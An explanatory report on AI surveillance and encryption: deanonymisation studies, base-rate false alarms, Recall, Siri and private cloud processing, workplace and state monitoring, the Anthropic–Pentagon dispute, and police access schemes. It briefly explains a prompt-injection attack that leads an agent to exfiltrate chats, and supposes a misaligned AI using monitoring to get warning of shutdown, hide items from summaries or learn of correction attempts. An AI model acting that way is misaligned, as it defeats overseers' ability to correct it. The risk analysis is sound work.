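Older methods could do little with ordinary prose. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings on Netflix with named ratings elsewhere, but those ratings were already structured data. When Lermen and colleagues adapted that attack to the same LinkedIn profiles, it found 0.1% of the accounts at 99% precision. Using language models for extraction and search raised this to 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised it to 45.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model read and compare the candidates' profiles.

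These figures probably overstate the danger to people who take care. The researchers acknowledge that someone who publicly links two accounts isn't trying to hide, and may reveal more than an anonymous writer would, even after a model has removed the obvious clues. They partly avoided this problem by splitting Reddit users' histories in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and testing whether the method could match them. It identified about a third of the users at 99% precision. But two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's official and secret accounts, so this test was also easier than the real task.

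People are easier to identify when they write more. In another test, the method tried to match people across Reddit communities by what they said about films. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A single anonymous complaint is therefore much safer than a long-running anonymous blog, unless it contains details that only a few people know. The engineer's complaint might contain such details, since few employees can have noticed that a particular test record changed on a particular night.

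An employer also has fewer people to consider. Lermen and colleagues found that recall at 90% precision rose from about 55% with 89,000 candidates to 68% with 1,000. A company has years of its employees' email to compare with an anonymous post, and it knows who was working on what. But colleagues resemble one another more than random Hacker News users do, and nobody in these experiments tried to pick one engineer out of a team of 30 with similar jobs.

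The available defences are modest. Websites can limit how quickly outsiders download users' posts, but that doesn't stop an employer from searching its own mail server. AI providers can train models to refuse to unmask people. The researchers doubt that this will work, because each stage of the method looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or compare texts. Having another AI rewrite the post would disguise the author's style, but that helps less against this method, which depends mainly on what people say. Removing every revealing fact might also remove the complaint.

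Careful redaction can still work in some settings. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and others in which even the best language models tested struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles. The sealed poll described earlier avoids the problem because an engineer who answers only yes or no gives a model no prose to analyse.

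### False alarms in a whole population

A classifier that is right about nearly everyone can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a target, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. Among 10,000 people, it flags about ten innocent people and at most one target, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are targets, is at most about 9%. If it finds only a fifth of the targets, it flags about 50 innocent people for each target it finds.

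If a share b of the population are targets, and the classifier has recall R and a false-alarm rate f, then precision is bR / (bR + (1 − b)f). When targets are rare, precision depends mostly on f. Anyone planning to monitor a whole population therefore needs to know whether f is 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, but the laboratory tests were too small to distinguish these rates.

In the Whisper Leak projections, the published precision at 50% recall was 10.5% for four of the models. One false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary conversations would produce exactly this figure, and 2,340 is about a fifth of the 11,716 that the researchers collected. If the test was that size, a projected precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms among those conversations.

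That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the classifier would raise no false alarms among 10,000. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 0.13%, slightly higher than in the example above. At that rate, precision at 20% recall would be under 2% instead of 100%. McDonald and Bar Or repeated each test five times with different random splits of the data, which narrows the range somewhat. They also recommend reading their projections conservatively.

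Lermen and colleagues similarly project that even if only one person in 10,000 has an account to find, their method could still find 9% of those accounts at 90% precision. That would require no more than about one false identification per million people without a matching account. They argue that although their recall may be too optimistic, their rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary internet users. But their test included only 5,000 people without a matching account, which is far too few to measure a rate of one in a million, even if they are right that the rate carries over.

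A more convincing test would be expensive but possible. A researcher would need to run a classifier on about 300,000 ordinary conversations without a single false alarm to show with reasonable confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.001%. The conversations would have to come from real people using many kinds of device over several months, because a classifier that works on one week's traffic from a cloud server may fail on the next month's traffic from phones.

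A watcher can reduce false alarms by waiting for a person to be flagged repeatedly. Requiring two flags would cut a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to one in a million if mistakes were independent, but they often aren't. A bank's compliance officer who asks a chatbot about money laundering every week will probably set off a false alarm each time.

People who know they are monitored may also become more guarded, which none of these experiments measured. The most determined plotters will probably become guarded sooner than an engineer with a vague worry, so a classifier could catch fewer plotters while flagging as many innocent people as before.

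False alarms give much less protection inside a company. Suppose ten of a company's 5,000 employees are discussing whether to refuse to work on a model. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a recall of 50% would flag about five innocent people and five of the ten. Half of those flagged would really be involved, compared with 5% if the same classifier searched a population in which one person in 10,000 was a target. The share is higher in the company because targets are 20 times as common there.

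The precision a watcher needs also depends on what the watcher plans to do. Police who want to search someone's home should need strong evidence, and 20 false leads for every true one would waste much of their time. An executive who only wants to keep possible troublemakers off a project can remove every flagged employee without proving anything. A misaligned AI that only wanted warning of a shutdown wouldn't need to know which safety staff were involved.

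## AI monitoring already in use on devices, at work and by states

Someone monitoring messages doesn't need traffic analysis if an AI model can already read them in plain text on a phone, on a company server or in an intelligence agency's database. The evidence of such monitoring varies in quality. A product's manual shows what the product can do, but rarely who uses it or on whom. For some of the most worrying uses, the only evidence comes from an unnamed source.

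### Recording the screen

End-to-end encryption does not protect a message from software that can read the recipient's screen. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of some Windows 11 computers, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, recognises the text and lets the user search it in ordinary language. If the engineer's colleague has switched Recall on and opens her encrypted message on his laptop, Recall may keep a copy, even if she set the message to delete itself.

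Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and put it on hold the next month, after the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that it kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database. The version released in April 2025 is much better protected. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall saves screenshots only if the user opts in, encrypts them, keeps them on the computer and checks the user's identity before showing them. Microsoft says it can't view the screenshots.

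Signal decided to block Recall anyway. Its Windows app now marks its window as copyright-protected, as film services do to prevent screenshots, so Recall captures only a blank rectangle. Writing for Signal, jlund (2025) explained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Microsoft had given app developers no better tool, although Recall already left out private browsing windows. The block can stop screen readers for blind people from working, so users can turn it off. It protects only the computer it runs on, so the engineer's setting has no effect on her colleague's laptop.

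In March 2026 Hagenah reported a way into the new version of Windows Recall. He considers its encryption sound, but the program that displays the screenshots receives them after decryption and runs outside the protected part of the computer. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that malware running under the user's account can wait for the user to sign in and then copy everything. Microsoft closed the case in April. In a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, Microsoft said that Hagenah had not bypassed a security boundary and that time limits restrict what an attacker can take.

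Microsoft has a point, since malware acting as the user can already read whatever she opens. Without Recall, though, the malware would mostly have to wait for her to open things. Recall also gives it a searchable record of what she read in the past.

### Agents that work inside apps

AI agents may need even wider access. Apple (2026) describes a new Siri that searches a user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen and carries out tasks in several apps. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a demonstration in which Siri planned a party to watch a World Cup match, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages and drafted an invitation to a group chat. Siri can search another company's app only if the developer connects that app to Apple's search system, so Signal could decline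 to connect its app.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, thinks developers may not keep that choice. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has predicted that Copilot will do people's Christmas shopping by following the family group chat. In an interview summarised in The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker said this would require access to her credit card, calendar and Signal messages, among other things, and called it "a kind of a backdoor". Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, quotes her as saying that such access "really nullifies our reason for being".

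Whittaker considers prompt injection the most likely attack. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose the engineer's colleague asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains invisible instructions to send his recent chats to a certain address. If the agent follows them, the attacker gets the engineer's message without breaking any encryption. Whittaker is describing a risk that follows from how agents work, not a known theft of Signal messages.

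Meta told Nolan that its AI features work only when users choose to use them, and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it. That is a reasonable answer about a chatbot, but it doesn't address agents that can search every conversation on a phone.

### Private processing in the cloud

The largest models don't fit on a phone, so the phone has to send text to a server, where the model can process it only in unencrypted form. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design from 2024, therefore gives up complete end-to-end encryption and relies on servers that are meant to keep none of the data and to be open to outside inspection.

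Before sending a request, the phone verifies which software the server is running. The server provides an attestation, which includes a signed fingerprint of its code, and the phone checks the fingerprint against a public log. If the fingerprint is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of approved servers can decrypt it. Another company relays the request and hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a server that has been tampered with. The server deletes the text after answering. It has no remote login, so Apple's staff can't inspect it while it works.

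Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that summarises unread messages and suggests replies. It runs in trusted execution environments, sealed-off parts of a processor that even the server's owner should not be able to read.

Such a system is hard to build correctly. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint of its code. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to add software that copied every message, without changing the fingerprint. Because of another flaw, an attacker who broke into a server just once could have reused its proof indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems,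 including these two, and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why.

In June 2026 Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute system to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify the most sensitive components. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

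In August 2026, Meta began a limited test of Scam Alert, WhatsApp's newest AI feature. If a user turns it on, a small model on her phone, rather than in the cloud, checks messages from people outside her contacts and warns her about likely scams. Meta receives only approximate totals of warnings and of users' responses, unless a user chooses to share messages. Meta also publishes a fingerprint of every version of the model before releasing it, so that the company can't secretly send one person a version that looks for something else.

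| System | What the design protects | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Past screens, from Microsoft and other users of the computer | Microsoft, and every program running under the user's account |
| Apple's private cloud | Requests, from Apple's staff and outside attackers | Apple's chips and software, plus Google, Intel and Nvidia hardware for some requests |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Messages sent for AI processing, from Meta and the relay company | Meta's code, AMD and Nvidia hardware, and the outside companies that run the relay and the log |
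| WhatsApp Scam Alert | Messages from strangers, from everyone but the recipient | The WhatsApp app, and the outside company that signs each model |

The sender also has to trust the recipient, who may ask for an AI summary. Meta offers a setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, that keeps a sensitive chat out of AI features.

The cloud systems would help keep the engineer's message from an employer or a government that tried to get it from Apple or Meta, but an AI would still read it. If that AI were misaligned, it would have trouble warning other copies of itself, because the server is supposed to forget each request and reply only to the user's phone. It could still leave her question out of her colleague's summary. An agent that can also send emails and open files has more ways to pass on what it reads, and Apple now runs some of its agents in the private cloud.

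### AI that reads staff messages

Employers can read messages on the company's chat and mail servers without access to anyone's phone. Microsoft's Communication Compliance checks staff emails and Teams chats for breaches of company policy. Its ready-made classifiers have included "corporate sabotage", "leavers" (staff who seem about to resign) and "workplace collusion", which looks for secretive behaviour such as concealing information. If the engineer wrote "Did your copy change too? Let's not discuss it here", the collusion classifier might well flag her. By default, Microsoft hides employees' names from the people who review flagged messages.

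CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, whose AI analyses messages on Slack, Teams and similar services. Aware said it held data on about 20 billion interactions by more than three million employees. Delta told CNBC it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment among its staff and to keep legally required records. Aware's chief executive said its sentiment tool could not name individuals, but a separate tool for investigations could.

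The evidence about technology companies ranges from open statements, such as Benioff's about Slackbot, to the single anonymous account of OpenAI's leak-tracing tool. Nobody has shown that an AI company has used a model to find employees with safety concerns. Companies rarely publish how they look for insiders, partly because the details would help a thief.

Employers have security and legal reasons to monitor staff. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND recommended that AI companies run insider-threat programmes to help prevent the theft of their models. US brokerage firms have a legal duty to keep and supervise business messages, and regulators have fined financial companies more than two billion dollars for letting staff discuss business on unrecorded apps such as WhatsApp. A banker who moved a work conversation to Signal could be breaking the rules just by doing so.

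These reasons justify looking for particular offences, but an employer can search the same messages for critics. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team would use AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications. The agency disputed the report, so this remains an allegation.

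### How states use language models

Much of the public evidence of AI monitoring by governments comes from China and concerns public posts. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag sensitive content. The system's highest priorities included pollution, food scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes, all subjects that sometimes lead to protests in China. King and colleagues found a similar choice of subjects among human censors a decade earlier. A model can also catch veiled criticism that a keyword filter would miss. TechCrunch could not establish who built the system, but the purpose stated in its instructions was "public opinion work", a term the Chinese government uses for censorship and propaganda.

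In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services live reports about protests in Western countries. OpenAI thought the tool itself ran on another company's freely available model.

OpenAI's October 2025 report described accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help planning a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. Another asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, and the model returned only public information. The second request is the closest of these cases to the engineer's fear, because someone was using a language model to find people who were organising. These reports probably miss most government use, since OpenAI can see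 what its customers type but not what a police force does with a model running on the force's own computers.

Evidence about private messages is rarer. In March 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was building a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and texts. A former intelligence official who led the project had spoken publicly about gathering as much Arabic text as possible. The journalists' sources expected the model to answer questions about the people under surveillance, but it was unclear whether the unit had started using it. The army would not discuss the model and said it uses various intelligence methods to stop terrorism.

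### The cost of reading everything

Once a watcher has the text, an AI can read it cheaply. A billion messages a day, at 30 tokens each, come to 30 billion tokens. In 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, reading all the messages would cost $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. At the rate assumed earlier, 2,880 messages a shift, human readers would need about 347,000 shifts a day. Tokens have generally become cheaper since 2025, so the same AI reading would probably cost less now.

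To be useful, the model also needs instructions. Sending 200 tokens of instructions with every message raises the cost to $23,000 a day, but sending 100 messages with each set of instructions brings it back down to $3,200. A one-token verdict on every message adds $400 a day at Google's price for output.

Many messages also make sense only in context, so a better model could reread each message the cheap model flags, along with 3,000 tokens of the surrounding conversation. If the cheap model flags one message in 1,000 and the better model costs $5 per million tokens, this adds $15,000 a day, bringing the total to $18,600 a day, or under $7 million a year. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day. Reading that many in the same way would cost nearly $700 million a year, which the largest intelligence services could afford.

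The company in the earlier example, whose 5,000 employees send 200,000 messages a day, could have the cheap model read every message once for 60 cents a day.

Acting on the results costs more. If 1% of the million flagged messages still looked serious after the second reading, investigators would have 10,000 cases a day. Handling them at ten minutes each would take about 210 people. The estimate also leaves out the cost of getting the text, which end-to-end encryption can make very high, so it shows only that the price of AI would not stop a government that already had the messages.

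### Anthropic and the Department of War

AI companies can refuse to let a government use their models for surveillance, and in 2026 Anthropic's refusal led to a dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic's contract with the department dated from 2024. The 2025 renewal ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to ASIS's *Legal Report*.

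In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the Department of War to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Department's systems was a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Department ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using them.

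S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the Department says it needs Claude for "all lawful uses" and can't let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in an emergency. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, concern broad areas of use. It considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and AI too unreliable for such weapons. In its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic says the Department had earlier agreed to the same conditions.

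Both sides say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans, so they disagree largely about who decides what counts as mass surveillance. The Department's wording rules out only what the law forbids, as the government and the courts interpret it. One can defend that on democratic grounds, since voters can't remove a company's directors. But a contract that allows any lawful use would permit surveillance that no law yet forbids, such as the mass recording of public conversations that Amodei worries about. The dispute is about what the Department may do with Claude, and is not evidence that it has used Claude to monitor Americans.

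Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have split. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She ruled that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

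On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

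Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

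Even if Anthropic wins, a supplier's refusal is a limited safeguard, because the government can buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Hegseth's deadline, and said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. An agency that runs a freely available model on its own computers doesn't need any supplier's consent.

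## Police access to encrypted messages: benefits claimed and harms recorded

Even a government with cheap AI cannot read most end-to-end encrypted messages, because the service never holds them in plain text. Police forces and intelligence agencies have been asking for a way around encryption since the early 1990s. They have a serious case, since encryption protects people who abuse children, sell drugs or plan attacks along with everyone else.

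### What investigators say they lose

In 2021 a British court jailed David Wilson for 25 years for 96 sexual offences against children. He had posed as a girl on Facebook, persuaded boys to send him sexual images and then blackmailed them. Facebook noticed his accounts, reported them and later supplied more than 250,000 messages. Britain's National Crime Agency said Wilson might still be abusing children if end-to-end encryption had hidden those messages.

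Technology companies send most such reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes them to police forces. It received 36.2 million in 2023. In 2024, after Meta had begun encrypting Messenger by default, it received reports of 29.2 million incidents, and it attributed part of the fall to encryption. One widely shared video can produce thousands of reports, so these figures don't show how many offenders or children were involved, and many reports contain too little information for police to act on. Still, some of the missing reports would probably have concerned men like Wilson. Most reports come from companies checking everybody's content rather than from police reading a suspect's messages under a warrant. EU governments have been negotiating over the first kind of access.

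Terrorism cases are rarer, and the public figures are less informative about encryption. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said in October 2024 that it and the police had stopped 43 late-stage attack plots since March 2017, but did not say how many they would have missed had they been unable to read messages. The FBI used to say that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted counting many of them more than once, and the Washington Post put the real number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

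### EncroChat and ANOM

The best evidence that access works comes from organised crime. EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for six months of service. French police repeatedly found the phones on members of drug gangs and discovered that the company's servers were in France. With a court's permission, a French and Dutch team installed malware on the servers and then on the phones (Partouche and Berthélémy, 2024). According to the Court of Appeal's *Connor Palmer & Ors v National Crime Agency* (2024), the NCA understood that the software first copied everything stored on a phone, then collected new messages as the phone stored them. Because the software took messages from the phones, the police did not need to break the encryption.

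By June 2023, the operation against the encrypted messaging service EncroChat had led police to arrest 6,558 people and seize 103.5 tonnes of cocaine, 923 weapons and almost €740 million in cash, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, also credits the operation with preventing attempted murders. The European Commission (2020) reported that police had found a soundproofed torture chamber, with a dental chair and scalpels, before anyone had used it.

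These totals cover many countries and count arrests rather than convictions, though courts had by then imposed prison sentences totalling 7,134 years. Eurojust estimates that EncroChat had more than 60,000 users, which would mean police arrested about 11% of them. Partouche and Berthélémy count 32,000, which would raise the share to about 20%. Eurojust describes all 115 million intercepted conversations as criminal, and the Court of Appeal said criminals were wholly or very nearly the only users. These descriptions may be right, but the arrest figures can't confirm them.

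The FBI had access to messages on ANOM phones from the start of the operation. After shutting down an earlier criminal phone company, Phantom Secure, it recruited someone who was developing a successor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the FBI hoodwinked global crime networks* (2021). *AN0M in the High Court* (Balani, 2026) explains that whenever a user pressed "send", the app secretly created a second message containing a copy of the first and some metadata. Criminals recommended the phones to each other, and more switched to ANOM after EncroChat closed. The operation ended in June 2021 with more than 800 arrests and the seizure of 32 tons of drugs and 250 guns.

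Neither operation weakened Signal or WhatsApp. Police could justify reading every user's messages on the targeted services because the phones were expensive, did little besides messaging and sold mainly to criminals. That justification doesn't apply to people using ordinary apps. But a special phone for whistleblowers would share one of EncroChat's weaknesses, because everyone worth watching would use the same small service.

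### Evidence that defendants cannot check

Defendants have challenged these operations in several countries, mostly without success. British law generally keeps messages intercepted in transit out of court but allows police to use stored messages taken from a device under a hacking warrant, so much of the argument has been about exactly when the software copied each message. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, the NCA had its first warrant revoked because the application did not explain enough, and a senior judge approved a second on 26 March 2020. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to hear a challenge to that second warrant.

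Evidence can be hard for defendants to challenge when they don't know how police got it. France classifies the method used to collect EncroChat data as a defence secret. Partouche, a defence lawyer, and Berthélémy, of the digital rights group EDRi, say the data contained many errors, including wrong senders and times. In *EncroChat* (2024), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, let prosecutors obtain such evidence from another country without a judge's order. It also told courts to disregard evidence that is likely to decide the facts if the defendant is in no position to comment on it.

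Similar disputes continue over Sky ECC, another encrypted phone service. French police began intercepting its traffic in June 2019, Dutch specialists worked out how to decrypt it, and from February 2021 police could read messages live. In October 2026 an Italian court excluded Sky ECC evidence because the defendants had no court where they could challenge the French operation. Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the EU court, has since concluded that France must let foreign suspects bring such challenges, according to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026). He did not call the operation unlawful, and the court has not yet ruled. Austria's constitutional court has told judges to check whether foreign police violated Austrian fundamental rights, as a defence lawyer reports in APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026).

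Australia's parliament responded to doubts about ANOM by passing a law in 2024 that backed the police's position. Two defendants argued that parliament had taken over the courts' job, but the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the law in *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025).

In the Sky ECC cases, police from several countries cooperated for years in a way that left no court able to review the whole operation. This matters even to people with no sympathy for cocaine traffickers, because the same courts would have to protect political opponents if a government hacked their phones.

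### One group that could kill millions

Governments also worry about a group with a weapon far deadlier than guns. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had scientists and plenty of money, and had also tried to use anthrax. A similar group with better technology might kill millions.

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom develops this worry into an argument for preparing extensive surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

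The part of his argument that concerns surveillance runs as follows:

1. Some future technology may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with materials that are easy to get.
2. A few people would use it whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they could plausibly number more than one person in a million.
3. Threats of punishment cannot stop these people, and bans cannot remove the materials.
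4. The state therefore has to catch them while they are preparing, which means monitoring everyone closely.

If one in a million of the world's eight billion people attempted an attack, police would have to stop about 99.99% of the 8,000 attempts to expect no more than one success. Reading the messages of known suspects would stop a far smaller share. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Encryption would no longer keep messages private, because the cameras would record what people typed.

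Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should build this system. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, and warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he thinks the danger is a reason to increase the state's capacity for surveillance, perhaps by building a system in advance and using little of it, because a dangerous discovery could leave only hours to react.

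One reply is that very few people want to kill everybody, and those who do are seldom competent. Aum Shinrikyo had chemists and still killed far fewer people than it hoped to. But Bostrom argues that technology may reduce the competence needed in the future.

A stronger reply is that the surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe. A tyrant who inherited the surveillance tags could prevent any opposition from forming, and resentment of constant monitoring might make more people willing to destroy civilization. The system also relies on an AI to interpret the recordings, and if that AI were misaligned, it would learn of any attempt to correct it during the first conversation about it.

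Narrower measures might remove much of the danger without anyone reading private messages. Bostrom himself suggests screening the staff of some biology laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Logging requests to the strongest AI models, discussed earlier, is a similar measure. These measures would not stop a weapon that people could make from kitchen supplies, but most dangerous technologies start out difficult and need special equipment.

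Bostrom's argument therefore only modestly supports police demands for access to encrypted messages. Such access could expose a group, whose members have to talk to each other, but would do little against someone working alone.

### Spare keys and silent participants

Police want a court to be able to order a company to decrypt a particular suspect's messages. The oldest proposal is key escrow, in which someone other than the users keeps a copy of each key. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into halves held by two agencies. With every call, the chip sent a block of data from which police holding both halves could work out that call's key. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that the check on this block was only 16 bits long, so a user could find a false block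 that passed after about 65,000 automated attempts. The call would still be encrypted, but police would be unable to decrypt it. The government soon gave up on the chip.

When the idea of guaranteed police access returned, Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other security experts wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), which remains the standard technical case against it. The paper makes three main objections. First, modern apps delete each message key soon after use, so that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't read last year's messages. Escrow would require someone to keep a way of recovering those messages. Second, extra access makes systems more complicated, which creates more places for mistakes. Third, whoever holds the keys becomes a very attractive target for hackers.

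Supporters of access point out that companies already guard valuable keys. Apple has long held keys to most of its users' iCloud backups, and no mass theft of those keys has come to light. But in 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. A police key would also be harder to protect than one a company rarely uses, because police would use it in thousands of investigations a year.

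In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a method that needs no store of keys. Messaging services tell each phone which keys belong to the people in a conversation. When the engineer messages her colleague, the service could secretly add a third key belonging to the police and stop her app from showing that anyone had joined. Her phone would then encrypt a copy for this hidden participant, called a "ghost". Levy and Robinson compared the method to attaching crocodile clips to a telephone line, and said it could be applied to one suspect at a time. They expected people to eventually find out how any such scheme worked, but doubted that this would drive criminals to other apps, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

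Levy and Robinson's ghost proposal leaves the encryption intact but requires the app to misreport who is in the conversation. In 2019 Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and dozens of other companies, campaigners and experts objected that users could no longer trust any app to identify the people they were talking to. Some apps now publish tamper-evident logs of users' keys, which would make a secret extra key easier to notice, so the ghost would have to defeat those too. The proposal would expose fewer messages than a stolen escrow database because it cannot recover past conversations. But anyone who took control of the mechanism could add a participant, including an AI, to any future conversation.

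### Intruders in the wiretap systems

Since 1994 US law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into systems that several companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied call records and some information about court-ordered surveillance. They had also accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. Chinese intelligence could use a list of wiretaps to learn which of its agents the FBI had found.

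In December CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, such as Signal. An FBI official also recommended encryption, but the bureau still demanded access. The official specified "responsibly managed" encryption, by which the bureau means encryption that a company can undo when a court orders it to.

Salt Typhoon only partly supports the claim, often made by opponents of police access, that every back door eventually lets in the wrong people. The hackers also exploited old flaws in routers, and they could have stolen call records from a network with no wiretap system. An earlier Greek case is clearer evidence. In 2004 intruders secretly switched on the lawful-interception software that the supplier had built into Vodafone Greece's exchanges, and used it to listen to about 100 phones for months, including the prime minister's.

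### Britain's order to Apple

Britain is now the main test of government power over encryption. Apple normally encrypts a user's iCloud backups but keeps the keys, so it can give police the contents. If a backup includes the key to the user's stored messages, Apple can decrypt those too, even though it could not read them while they were being sent. If the user turns on an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, only the user's devices hold the keys to most of the data.

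In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. FIPR's *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) says the order covered Apple's users worldwide. The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. Later that month Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, and it also began a legal challenge. A court document based on "assumed facts", reported by Computer Weekly, described the order as covering everything stored on iCloud, including data not protected by that setting.

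In August 2025 the US government announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demands, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Britain then reportedly issued a second notice, limited to British users. The campaign group EFF (2025) argued that the narrower demand was no better. Apple brought a new challenge in 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a technical capability notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would harm national security, but the judges found that it would tell enemies little they didn't already know from the press. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties aim for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. New users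 in Britain still can't turn on Apple's Advanced Data Protection setting. People who had already turned it on still have it, though Apple says they will eventually have to switch it off.

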